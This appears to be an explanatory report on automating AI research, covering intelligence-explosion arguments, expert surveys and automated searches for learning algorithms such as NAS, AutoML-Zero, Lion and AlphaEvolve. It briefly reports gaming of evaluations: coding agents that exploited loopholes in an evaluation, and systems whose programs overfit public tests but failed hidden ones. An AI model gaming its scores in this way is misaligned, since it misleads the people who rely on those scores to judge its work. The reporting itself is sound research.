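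Walsh considered the "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. The argument is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, largely because they were bigger and had more data, but this had not helped them improve the learning algorithm. People had made those improvements, with difficulty. If the same were true of all AI systems, the argument would rule out acceleration from self-improvement. The argument is weaker for a system whose task is to design learning algorithms, because getting better at that task could help with the next design. The evidence in 2016 supported Walsh, but it came from systems that nobody had built for AI research.

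Walsh also raised the possibility of diminishing returns, as Chalmers had earlier. In his example each generation gains half as much as the last, so intelligence never more than doubles, but progress could still accelerate for a while if the rounds shorten quickly enough. Suppose a system with a score of 100 gains 50 points in a year, then 25 in three months, then 12.5 in about three weeks, with each round taking a quarter as long as the last. The rate of improvement doubles every round, even though the score never passes 200. Walsh added that the problems may get harder as science advances, which Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake". If they became hard enough, progress would slow even if the AI systems kept improving.

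The fifth argument is that intelligence may have fundamental limits. Machines must obey physical laws, and complex systems may have limits of their own, such as the 100 to 250 stable relationships that people seem able to maintain. Such limits would prevent intelligence from growing endlessly. Walsh admitted that human intelligence may be nowhere near them, so machines could still quickly become much more intelligent than people.

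Finally, some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers barely help. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. For some other problems, no ordinary computer can solve every case. These limits mean that no machine can solve everything, but they would prevent AI research from accelerating only if better AI depended on solving such problems exactly. Walsh noted that AI researchers often get by with rough methods that work well in practice.

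Walsh also pointed out that exponential growth never becomes infinite at any date, unlike the function 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that even faster-than-exponential growth can remain finite at every date.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matched each of Walsh's six arguments with a similar one from his own earlier work, but he still leaned towards thinking an intelligence explosion would happen. He and Walsh differed mainly over how much the obstacles would matter, which the arguments alone could not settle.

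### What companies hoped to gain

Companies could benefit from automation without an intelligence explosion. Tools like Facebook's would put machine learning into more products and free the company's few specialists for harder problems. The plan did not require software to invent a learning algorithm, and it could succeed even if Walsh was right on every point.

Under Yampolskiy's scheme, people who use better tools to build better AI take part in an indirect kind of recursive improvement. He thought "self-improvement" didn't really fit, because the scientists themselves stayed the same. Such tools might still speed up AI development, depending on how much of the work they took over and how much people's limited time had been slowing progress.

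### What machine learning researchers expected

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, carried out in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that.

A larger survey followed in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This was a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's, which required only most professions and the ability of a typical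 human. Respondents had to assume that such machines existed and then estimate what would happen next. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fuller account of the results, gives these median answers:

| Chance that, after high-level machine intelligence exists | Within two years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 50% |
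| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |

The researchers disagreed widely. On the two-year questions, the middle half of answers ranged from 1 to 25 per cent in the top row and from 5 to 50 per cent in the bottom row. But the medians suggest that many who doubted a sudden explosion still expected a large speed-up within a generation.

Another question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, came closer to Good's argument. It asked respondents to assess the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Twenty-nine per cent thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

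The questions in the table cover the period that begins when machines can do every task, including AI research. Any speed-up from automating only part of that research would come earlier, so the answers give little idea of how large a speed-up people expected from it.

The survey also asked when the respondents' own job would be automated. The median answer gave an even chance that an AI researcher's work would be fully automated within 50 years, by around 2066, compared with 30 years for a surgeon's and ten for a truck driver's. But when other respondents were asked how likely AI researchers' work was to be automated within 50 years, their median answer was only 10 per cent. Grace and colleagues combined both kinds of answer by fitting a curve to each person's estimates, and got even later dates, ranging from 80 years away for people who had been undergraduates in Europe to 124 years for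 those who had been undergraduates in North America.

The answers were inconsistent in another way. Machines that can do every task can also do AI research, yet respondents asked about every task gave a median of 40 years, ten years sooner than the forecast for AI research alone. Because the wording affected the answers so much, the 2066 date is best taken as a sign that most researchers thought their job was safe for decades.

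AI Impacts also reported that the median respondent thought half as much researcher effort over the previous decade would have produced 30 per cent less progress. That corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5, meaning that 1 per cent more effort brings about 0.5 per cent more progress. Twice the effort would then bring roughly 40 per cent more progress, and ten times the progress would take nearly 90 times the effort. The last figure extrapolates a guess about halving effort far beyond what the survey asked, but it suggests why a researcher could expect AI to help a lot without expecting explosive progress.

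### Predictions that later events could check

One could tell Yudkowsky's three outcomes apart by watching a laboratory whose AI systems did more and more of the research while its staff and computing power stayed the same. In a fizzle, each new version would bring smaller gains. In combustion, progress would speed up gradually and depend on work across the economy. In an explosion, a single system could pull far ahead of all others. Bostrom's argument implied that general AI would not stay near human level for long, so several decades at that level would count against it, but slow progress before then would not.

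Yampolskiy's test was whether a program could redesign itself more than once. If its gains shrank as in his example, from 20 per cent to 3 per cent, it would be improving itself but would not be recursive in his sense. Walsh expected that people would have to program much of superhuman AI "painfully" themselves. An AI system that invented a better learning algorithm, then used it to get better at inventing, would be strong evidence against his meta-intelligence argument. He forecast that superhuman AI would arrive between about 2046 and 2056.

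The companies' hopes were easier to check, because one could count how many engineers without specialist training built useful models and see how the specialists spent their time. Facebook's leaders also expected people to stay involved in decisions.

Grace and colleagues asked when AI would have an even chance of mastering various skills used in AI research. Respondents gave dates of about 2024 for writing simple sorting programs from a specification and examples, and about 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. They gave a date of about 2059 for choosing and proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal.

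## What separates tuning a model from inventing an algorithm?

Mehanna's remark that Asimo could not yet invent an algorithm leaves open what would count as inventing one. One way to distinguish tuning from inventing more precisely is to ask what people decided before the search began, since a search can return only what its search space can express.

Suppose a tuner for the photo classifier can vary the learning rate, batch size, number of layers and layer width. With ten values for each setting, it covers 10⁴ = 10,000 models. In all of them, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, because the developers wrote the network that way.

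In December 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, described a different wiring. A residual connection carries the input of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers in the block compute. None of the tuner's 10,000 models has a residual connection. With a hundred values for each setting there would be 100 million models, and still none would have one. To add a fifth setting, "residual connections on or off", a developer has to know about the idea already. The space would then grow to only 20,000 models, and half of them would have the connections.

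Architecture searches gained the option of using skip connections, which are links that bypass layers, in much this way. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes simple search spaces that contain only chains of layers. Researchers later added skip connections, which they knew from networks that people had designed by hand.

The score also limits the result. A tuner that optimises only validation accuracy will select a model that scores 93.1 per cent over one that scores 93.0 per cent but runs ten times as fast.

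### Five levels of search

Automated searches fall into five levels, according to how much people still fix.

| Level | What the search can change | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hyperparameters | Values such as the learning rate | The list of settings, the architecture, the learning algorithm and the score |
| 2. Architecture | How given parts fit together | The parts, the rules for joining them, the learning algorithm and the score |
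| 3. Learning algorithm | The procedure that turns data into a model | The basic operations, the tasks and the score |
| 4. Program code | Any code in the project, including data preparation | The problem and the score |
| 5. Problem and measure | Which question to study and how to judge an answer | Broad aims and resources |

At level 2, people can still make most of the important choices. Elsken and colleagues describe a search that designs two small modules, called cells, by making 40 choices about their inputs and operations. People decide how to stack copies of the cells into a whole network. A later survey, also called *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), explains that good designs are easy to find in a small search space of hand-picked parts, while a large space of simpler parts takes longer to search but may contain truly new architectures.

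*AutoML* (2019) argues that the usual architecture searches stay within human network design because people chose the parts. It contrasts them with AutoML-Zero, a level 3 system that builds complete learning algorithms from operations such as sine, cosine and mean.

Agents that write code work at level 4. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) describes their search space as "mutable" because an agent can rewrite any part of the program instead of choosing from a list. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), an agent changed the data-mixing program so that some training data appeared more often, a change that a search over a fixed grid of settings could not have expressed. An agent with the photo classifier's code could add residual connections by changing F(x) to F(x) + x. At this level an agent can express almost any design, so the result depends on which changes it tries and how the score ranks them.

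Giving an agent more freedom than a tuning algorithm doesn't guarantee better results. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared agents with older tuning algorithms on a small language model, giving each the same computing budget. The tuning algorithms did better when both had to search a fixed space. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

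Agents that are free to redesign a model do not necessarily do so. *AutoRSE* (2026) classified 4,425 experiments that agents ran on recommender systems, and only 8.3 per cent changed the features, the architecture or the objective. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that agents offer little beyond the older tools if they only adjust numbers within a fixed architecture.

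Level 5 is still largely human work. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own research, describes an AI safety project from April 2026 in which agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

### How far a design departs from earlier ones

The levels describe what a system is free to change. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' designs differed from human ones. For each of six tasks, they divided published methods into modules and listed the choices people had made for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which their choices differ. Two photo classifiers that differ only in their learning rates are at distance 0, because hyperparameters don't count. If the loss function is one of the modules, also replacing it in one classifier would put them at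 distance 1.

Yang and colleagues counted a method as outside the space only if the modules could not describe it, and 96.8 per cent of the agents' methods fell inside. But a method that made a new choice within an existing module also counted as inside, so the number of inventions such a study finds depends partly on which modules people define. Residual connections, for example, would have been inside a space that had a module for how layers connect, but might have been outside one that didn't.

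### Is invention only a larger search?

One view is that tuning and inventing differ only in degree. Any learning algorithm can be written as a program, which is a string of characters, so a search through all possible strings would eventually find it. People who invent algorithms also try many variants and keep the ones that work. On this view, they mainly search a larger space than tuners do, with better guesses about where to look.

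Those guesses have to rule out nearly every string, because an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10⁴⁰ strings of just 20 characters, far too many to try. Describing invention as a search is accurate but doesn't explain how anyone finds the few strings worth testing.

The opposing view is that tuning and inventing differ in kind, because inventors do things that a search with a fixed space and a fixed score cannot. They create the space, notice when a result is strange and not merely bad, or realise that everyone has been asking the wrong question.

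Residual connections came from an unexpected result. On a set of small images, Kaiming He and colleagues found that a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images used for training. Larger networks often do worse on new images because they have memorised the training images, but that would not explain more errors on the training images themselves. He and colleagues reasoned that the deeper network should be able to match the shallower one, since one could copy the 20 trained layers and have the other 36 pass their input along unchanged. Training was failing to find a solution that good.

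They suspected that layers had trouble learning to leave their input alone, so they made this easy. In a block with a residual connection, the input passes through unchanged if F(x) is zero. They then tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using residual networks with no more weights than the plain ones:

| Layers | Error, plain network | Error, residual network |
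|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

A tuner faced with the same evidence would have moved towards shallower networks, because deeper ones scored worse. Even a search that could add the connections might have missed their value, because they made almost no difference at 18 layers.

The way He and colleagues found the idea supports the view that invention is different in kind from tuning. But others had similar ideas. Engineers had long trained networks with an extra layer linking the input directly to the output, and at about the same time, other researchers published highway networks, which had similar shortcuts with adjustable gates. Since two groups arrived at such similar designs, the idea was probably close to what people already knew, and a search over ways of connecting layers might have found it.

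The Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, also mixes tuning and invention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation. The leading translation models were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. The best also used attention, which lets a network draw on whichever words are most relevant. The Transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence.

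For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. A recurrent layer needs 50 sequential steps for a 50-word sentence, but an attention layer can process all 50 words at once, which made training much faster. The large Transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard translation score, after three and a half days of training on eight processors.

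Vaswani and colleagues write in a footnote to "Attention Is All You Need" that Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and that Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". The project needed both the proposal and much trial and error.

Most of the Transformer's parts were old, including the residual connections around every attention layer. Its main novelty was leaving out recurrence, which nearly everyone else had kept. A search space that offered attention only as an addition to a recurrent network could not have included this design. A search over program code could have found it, but would have needed to make two changes together. Without recurrence, the network has no information about word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a signal for each word's position. A search that only removed recurrence would probably have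 got a bad score and reversed the change.

A third advance looks like ordinary tuning. Developers with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing the data more slowly than the model's size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, an approach now known as Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work traced the 2020 error to the small size of the experiments and to parameters left out of the count, among other causes. The correction changed only how developers set two numbers, so it belongs at level 1. But a tuner that relied on the old formula would have repeated the mistake, and people had to doubt the formula to correct it.

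All three finished designs would fit into a larger search space, so they differ from tuned models only in degree. The process of finding them differs from tuning in kind, because people asked why a result was odd, what they could leave out and whether an earlier measurement was right, and a tuner does none of this.

Agents that write code could in principle ask such questions, but *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that they seldom reach new ideas. Of 252 solutions, each the best of three attempts, only three used a novel approach, and these applied familiar techniques to a new view of the task. One agent, for example, treated predicting the next frame of a video as estimating how things in the picture were moving. Another 16 solutions exploited loopholes in the evaluation. Agents that can write any code can also find such loopholes, so someone has to notice when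 the score no longer measures what they wanted.

### Why the difference matters for a feedback loop

Like auto-sklearn, the photo tuner cannot do better than the best design in its search space, however good it becomes at tuning. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit for kernels, such as those that Meta's agent optimised. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of the highest possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. If AI improved only the parts of the work with such low limits, progress would stall after what they call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, than with new architectures, which take many resources to test.

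A new algorithm can raise the best performance that tuning can reach by creating new configurations to try. Adding layers to a plain network soon stopped helping, but Kaiming He and colleagues used residual connections to successfully train networks with 152 layers. This made the number of layers worth tuning again, after it had seemed to offer little further improvement.

But a feedback loop may not need many inventions. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, developers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is now good at that kind of work, so people could supply an occasional new idea while AI did most of the rest.

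How far such a loop would get depends on how much progress comes from the rare ideas, and estimates differ greatly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credits the Transformer with about a sevenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, out of roughly 20,000-fold over nine years. Because gains multiply, its share is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and attribute 352-fold of it to the switch from the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, to the Transformer. By the same calculation, that share is 72 per cent. Without the Transformer, the remaining gain would be nearly 3,000-fold by the first estimate and less than tenfold by the second.

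Gundlach and colleagues get the larger share because they found that the Transformer's advantage grows with computing power. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* acknowledges that the 20 per cent share could be too low if the Transformer made it easier to use more computing power effectively.

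If the best new algorithms show their full value only at large scale, a loop that relies on small trials will tend to miss them. AI systems could run thousands of small experiments a day and keep improving the current architecture, yet repeatedly reject a replacement that does worse in small trials but better in large ones.

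## Have automated searches invented new algorithms?

In June 2016, a group mostly at Google DeepMind described software that had learned an update rule. Automated searches have since produced architectures, loss functions and programs that nobody had written before, but people chose the score that each search optimized.

### Learned update rules

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the usual update rule with a small neural network, g:

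w ← w + g(∂L/∂w, φ)

Here φ stands for g's own weights. The network g was an LSTM, so an update could depend on earlier slopes as well as the current one. The same small network updated every weight of the model being trained, keeping a separate memory for each one.

To train g, the researchers had it train a model for 100 steps, added up the model's losses over those steps, and adjusted g's parameters, φ, to reduce that sum. They repeated this on similar problems. They adjusted φ with Adam, a standard update rule that people had designed.

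On simple mathematical functions and a small classifier of handwritten digits, the learned rule reduced the loss faster than Adam and three other hand-designed rules. It still worked when Andrychowicz and colleagues doubled the classifier's width or added a layer, but it failed when they changed the activation function, which each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. The rule was new, but it suited only models much like the ones it was trained on. Because it was a set of network weights rather than a formula, nobody could read it to see why it worked.

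### Neural architecture search

Five months later, Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to design others. Their controller, a recurrent network, worked in a loop:

1. The controller describes a network one choice at a time. For each layer it picks the height, width and number of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. It also picks which earlier layers feed into this one.
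2. The software builds the network, trains it on 45,000 small photographs and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others.
3. The accuracy becomes a reward, R, and the controller's weights φ change according to the rule below.

φ ← φ + η(R − b) · ∂log P/∂φ

P is the probability that the controller gave to its list of choices, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. If a network does better than average, R − b is positive and similar choices become more likely, while a worse result makes them less likely. The controller gets better at proposing architectures during the search, but it never designs a better controller.

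The search tried 12,800 architectures, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* gives its duration as two weeks, but another survey, *AutoML*, gives 28 days, so the search used either about 11,000 or about 22,000 processor-days. It still covered almost none of the possible architectures. With four options per layer for each of filter height, filter width and number of filters, a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, versions, not counting the different ways to connect the layers.

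The best network from the search had an error rate of 3.65 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best hand-designed network with a similar layout had an error rate of 3.74 per cent and was slightly slower, but another hand-designed network in Zoph and Le's comparison reached 3.46 per cent. A second search produced a new recurrent cell that beat the LSTM at predicting English text. So in 2016 a search could already match very good human designers, but it needed an enormous amount of computation and only rearranged parts that people had supplied.

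A method called ENAS soon reduced the computation needed by letting all the candidates share one set of weights, so it didn't have to train each from scratch. It needed about ten hours on a single processor, according to *AutoML*.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, then tested how much the elaborate search methods contributed to the results. They picked architectures at random and dropped the bad ones early, much as Hyperband does with hyperparameters.

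| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Perplexity on English text |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| Random search with early stopping | 2.85% | 56.4 |

DARTS, a leading search method, beat random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. If random choices do almost as well as a trained controller, most of the credit belongs to the people who filled the search space with good designs.

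Li and Talwalkar did not rerun Zoph and Le's original search, whose code Google had not released, so their result doesn't settle how much that controller contributed. They also found that none of 12 architecture search papers from leading conferences gave enough information to repeat its experiments exactly.

### Evolving learning algorithms from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed layers, gradients and other hand-made machine-learning parts from the search space. Its 65 operations were ones that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. Each candidate program had three functions: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer.

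The search began with empty programs. In each cycle it picked a few at random, copied the best one, made a random change to the copy and removed the oldest program from the population. The change might add an instruction, delete one or alter what an instruction acted on. The largest experiments ran 10,000 search processes at once, and a typical run took five days.

Good programs were so rare that only about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method, even at fitting a simple linear relationship. Random search found no solutions to harder problems, but evolution did, because it kept partial improvements and built on them. Li and Talwalkar found the opposite in search spaces that people had filled with good designs.

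In one experiment, evolution produced backpropagation, the method that neural networks use to work out the slope of the loss for the weights in every layer. Real and colleagues had allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and had fixed the length of each function to match a known solution, so the search did not invent deep learning from scratch.

A more open experiment used nearly all the operations and tested programs on distinguishing two kinds of photograph. In 13 of 20 runs, the search produced a program that beat a human-designed two-layer neural network. With the same total computing power, the best program reached 84.1 per cent accuracy on the full-size images, against 82.2 per cent for the network. The program added noise to its input, multiplied inputs together, scaled its gradients to a fixed length and combined weights from different stages of training.

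Researchers already knew versions of all four techniques, but evolution rediscovered them without anyone putting them in the search space. It also found techniques that suited the problem. A falling learning rate appeared in all 30 runs when the programs had very little time to train, but in three of 30 when they had more time.

The search space still reflected human choices. Programs handled one example at a time, so the search could not find methods that compare the examples in a batch. The programs also had no loops, so the search would have had to find each layer of a deep network separately.

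### Lion

Lion, an update rule, is the clearest example of a useful new learning algorithm found by automated search. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They started from AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers were using, rather than from empty programs.

For each weight, Lion keeps one number, m, a running average of past slopes. With g for the current slope, it works like this:

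c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function turns any positive number into 1 and any negative number into −1, and the term λw pulls the weight gently towards zero. Suppose m is −0.01 and g is 0.2. Then c is 0.011, so the weight falls by η, leaving aside the pull towards zero. It would fall by the same amount if g were 20. The size of the slope can affect the direction of the step but not its size. Lion uses less memory than AdamW, which needs a second running average for each weight. One image model that needed at least 16 chips with AdamW needed only eight with Lion.

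Chen and colleagues tested whether tuning would have done as well. They ran another search that could change only AdamW's constants and gave it four times the computing power, but evolution that could rewrite the rule did much better. In a random search, the best of more than two million programs was much worse than AdamW.

The search took about 3,000 chip-days. It was feasible because each candidate trained only a tiny model, for less than 20 minutes. The models Chen and colleagues wanted to train could be more than 10,000 times as large. Many programs kept improving on the tiny models while getting worse on larger ones, so the team tested the promising programs on tasks about ten times larger, then those that passed on tasks 100 times larger.

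People also did part of the inventing, or at least simplified what the search found. The winning program contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and other steps that did nothing useful. Chen and colleagues removed them and noticed that three of the remaining lines amounted to taking a sign. Earlier rules had also used signs, but Lion combined them with a running average of gradients in a new way. It mixes the average with the current gradient in one proportion to compute the step and in another to update the average.

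Lion, a learning algorithm found by automated search, made image models up to 2 percentage points more accurate and cut the computing needed for some of them to as little as a fifth. Its advantage was smaller with small batches, and on some large language datasets it was not significantly better than AdamW. Google has used it in production to train the model that predicts clicks on search adverts.

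*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, warns that a rule found on small models may not carry over to training a full-size language model, so it recommends testing such rules at several model sizes. Lion's mixed results on language are consistent with that warning.

### Language models that propose the code

AutoML-Zero and Lion came from random changes, most of which were useless. A language model has learned from a great deal of existing code, so it can suggest changes that are more likely to make sense. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) announced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used a language model in this way to search for mathematical constructions. FunSearch prompts the model for a short program, runs the program, scores its output and uses the results to guide later prompts. It automatically discards programs that fail to run, so the model's mistakes do little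 harm.

One of its targets was the cap set problem, which Scientific American traces to the card game Set. In the game, three cards form a set if each feature, such as colour, is the same on all three or different on all three. The original puzzle is to find the largest number of cards that can lie on the table without containing a set. The answer for the game's 81 cards is 20, but with more features the problem quickly becomes too large to solve by checking every case.

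FunSearch found larger solutions than any previously known. Davis (2024) accepted this in a review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, but called the excitement unwarranted. He did not think FunSearch was especially promising compared with other uses of AI in mathematics. It was also searching for mathematical objects, not for better ways to train AI.

DiscoPOP applied a similar loop to language model training. Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. A common loss for this is log(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x measures how strongly training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, prompted a language model to write replacements for this loss. They trained a model with each one, added its score to the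 prompt and requested another.

The best result blends the usual logistic loss with an exponential one, e⁻ˣ, in proportions that change with x. The two losses are nearly equal when x is 2, at about 0.13 and 0.14. When x is −2, meaning that the model favours the wrong answer, they are 2.1 and 7.4, so the exponential loss penalises bad mistakes much more heavily. The blended loss also worked on tasks not used in the search.

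Lu and colleagues describe the loss as previously unknown, so it counts as a small invention in learning algorithms. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out how narrow the search was. It replaced only one function inside a loss that people had designed. Language models wrote the candidate functions after people had identified which part was worth changing.

### AlphaEvolve

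Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It extends the approach of FunSearch from short functions to whole programs in any programming language. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. Propose: language models receive some of the better programs so far and write changes to them.
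2. Run: the software compiles and runs each new program.
3. Score: the evaluator checks whether the result is correct and how good it is.
4. Keep: the best correct programs join the collection that supplies later prompts.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the last step also keeps some variety, for example by running separate populations. Otherwise the search could fill up with near-copies of one early success.

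AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the work in training neural networks. The school method for two 4×4 matrices needs 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company, reported that this broke a 56-year-old record. The method is a new algorithm in the ordinary sense, although it needs only 2 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

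A different result saved Google money. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips. This made one important kernel 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent speedup saves about 19 per cent of the kernel's running time. The two figures therefore imply that the kernel had taken up about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

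AlphaEvolve also made part of the attention calculation up to 32.5 per cent faster. According to Google Cloud, a better way of scheduling jobs recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and that Google's chip designers checked the change before putting it into an upcoming chip. These improvements make AI cheaper to train or run, but they don't change how a model learns. With the faster kernel, Gemini goes through the same training in less time.

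AlphaEvolve also depends on people choosing a good score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used it for mathematics and spent many months learning which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out only when they saw the results.

### What the successors search for

Other groups soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method doesn't depend on Google's private software.

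*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines what these systems change as they search, using 121 recorded runs of four of them on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The researchers used a language model to label every change and checked a sample of the labels by hand. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common kind of change. Changes to a program's basic structure were rarer, but each was more likely to raise the score.

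They also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their constants with 24 trials, most of them chosen by Bayesian optimisation. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the full run's best score. In one extreme case, the full run reached 0.52 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.89. Much of the later searching therefore did, less efficiently, what an ordinary tuner does. But the tuner started from a program written by the language models, and it could not have produced that program's structure.

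About 30 per cent of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. Scores could also mislead, because on the competitive programming problems two of the four systems often found programs that did better on the public tests but worse on the hidden ones.

*OPTScientist* (2026) narrows the search space again. Its agents look for new update rules for training transformers, but they write them in a language that people designed for the purpose. The language should prevent many of the invalid or fragile programs that unrestricted code search produces, while still letting agents combine building blocks such as momentum in new ways.

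### AI4AI-Bench

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) let agents change any part of a training procedure and recorded which parts they changed. Its ten tasks came from real research projects. One trains a language model to write code, and another shrinks a language model by deleting weights.

Chi and colleagues give an agent four hours on one processor to improve a project's code, with a quick, rough score to guide it. They then take only the code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with a test that the agent could not run. They run the project's original code in the same way, so a better result cannot be due to extra computing power.

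On every task, a model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. In the weight-deleting task, the original code left the language model with a perplexity of 53.4, and the best agents reduced it to 13.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss fell from ln 53.4 = 3.98 to ln 13.0 = 2.56, which is 36 per cent of the way to zero. This gives a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.42.

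Six systems, run at various levels of reasoning effort, had an average score of 0.166. The best, which used Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent did worse than the original code or returned no working model. The low averages partly reflect the scale, because a perplexity of 1 would require predicting every word with certainty, which no model could do. Chi and colleagues didn't have human experts try the tasks, so the scores can't show whether people would have done better in four hours.

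The main finding concerns what the agents changed. A language model sorted the changes in 263 submissions into two groups:

| What the submission changed | Submissions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only how training ran, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved version to keep | 141 | 0.126 |
| How the model learned: the loss, the training signal, the update rule or the data | 122 | 0.226 |

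More than half of the submissions did not change how the model learned, although the agents were told to improve the training algorithm. The share that did change it rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 64 per cent at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

The gap in scores doesn't prove that changing the algorithm caused the improvement, because the stronger systems made such changes more often and might have scored higher anyway. One task, in which a language model learns to solve puzzles on a board, also accounts for nearly half of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

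On that task, several agents got a perfect score by replacing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with imitation learning. They generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. This was a sensible change of method and far more than tuning, but imitation learning is an old technique. This approach also works only where software can already find the best moves, so it would not help much with problems that nobody knows how to solve.

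The best submissions to the weight-deleting task were similar. One agent retrained the model after deleting weights, using the original model's outputs as a guide. Developers already knew this technique, but the project's own code did not include the retraining step. *MLS-Bench*, which has 140 tasks, likewise found that agents were better at tuning than at inventing methods and could not reliably beat methods designed by people.

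### What searches have found at each level

The table sorts these results by the five levels of search.

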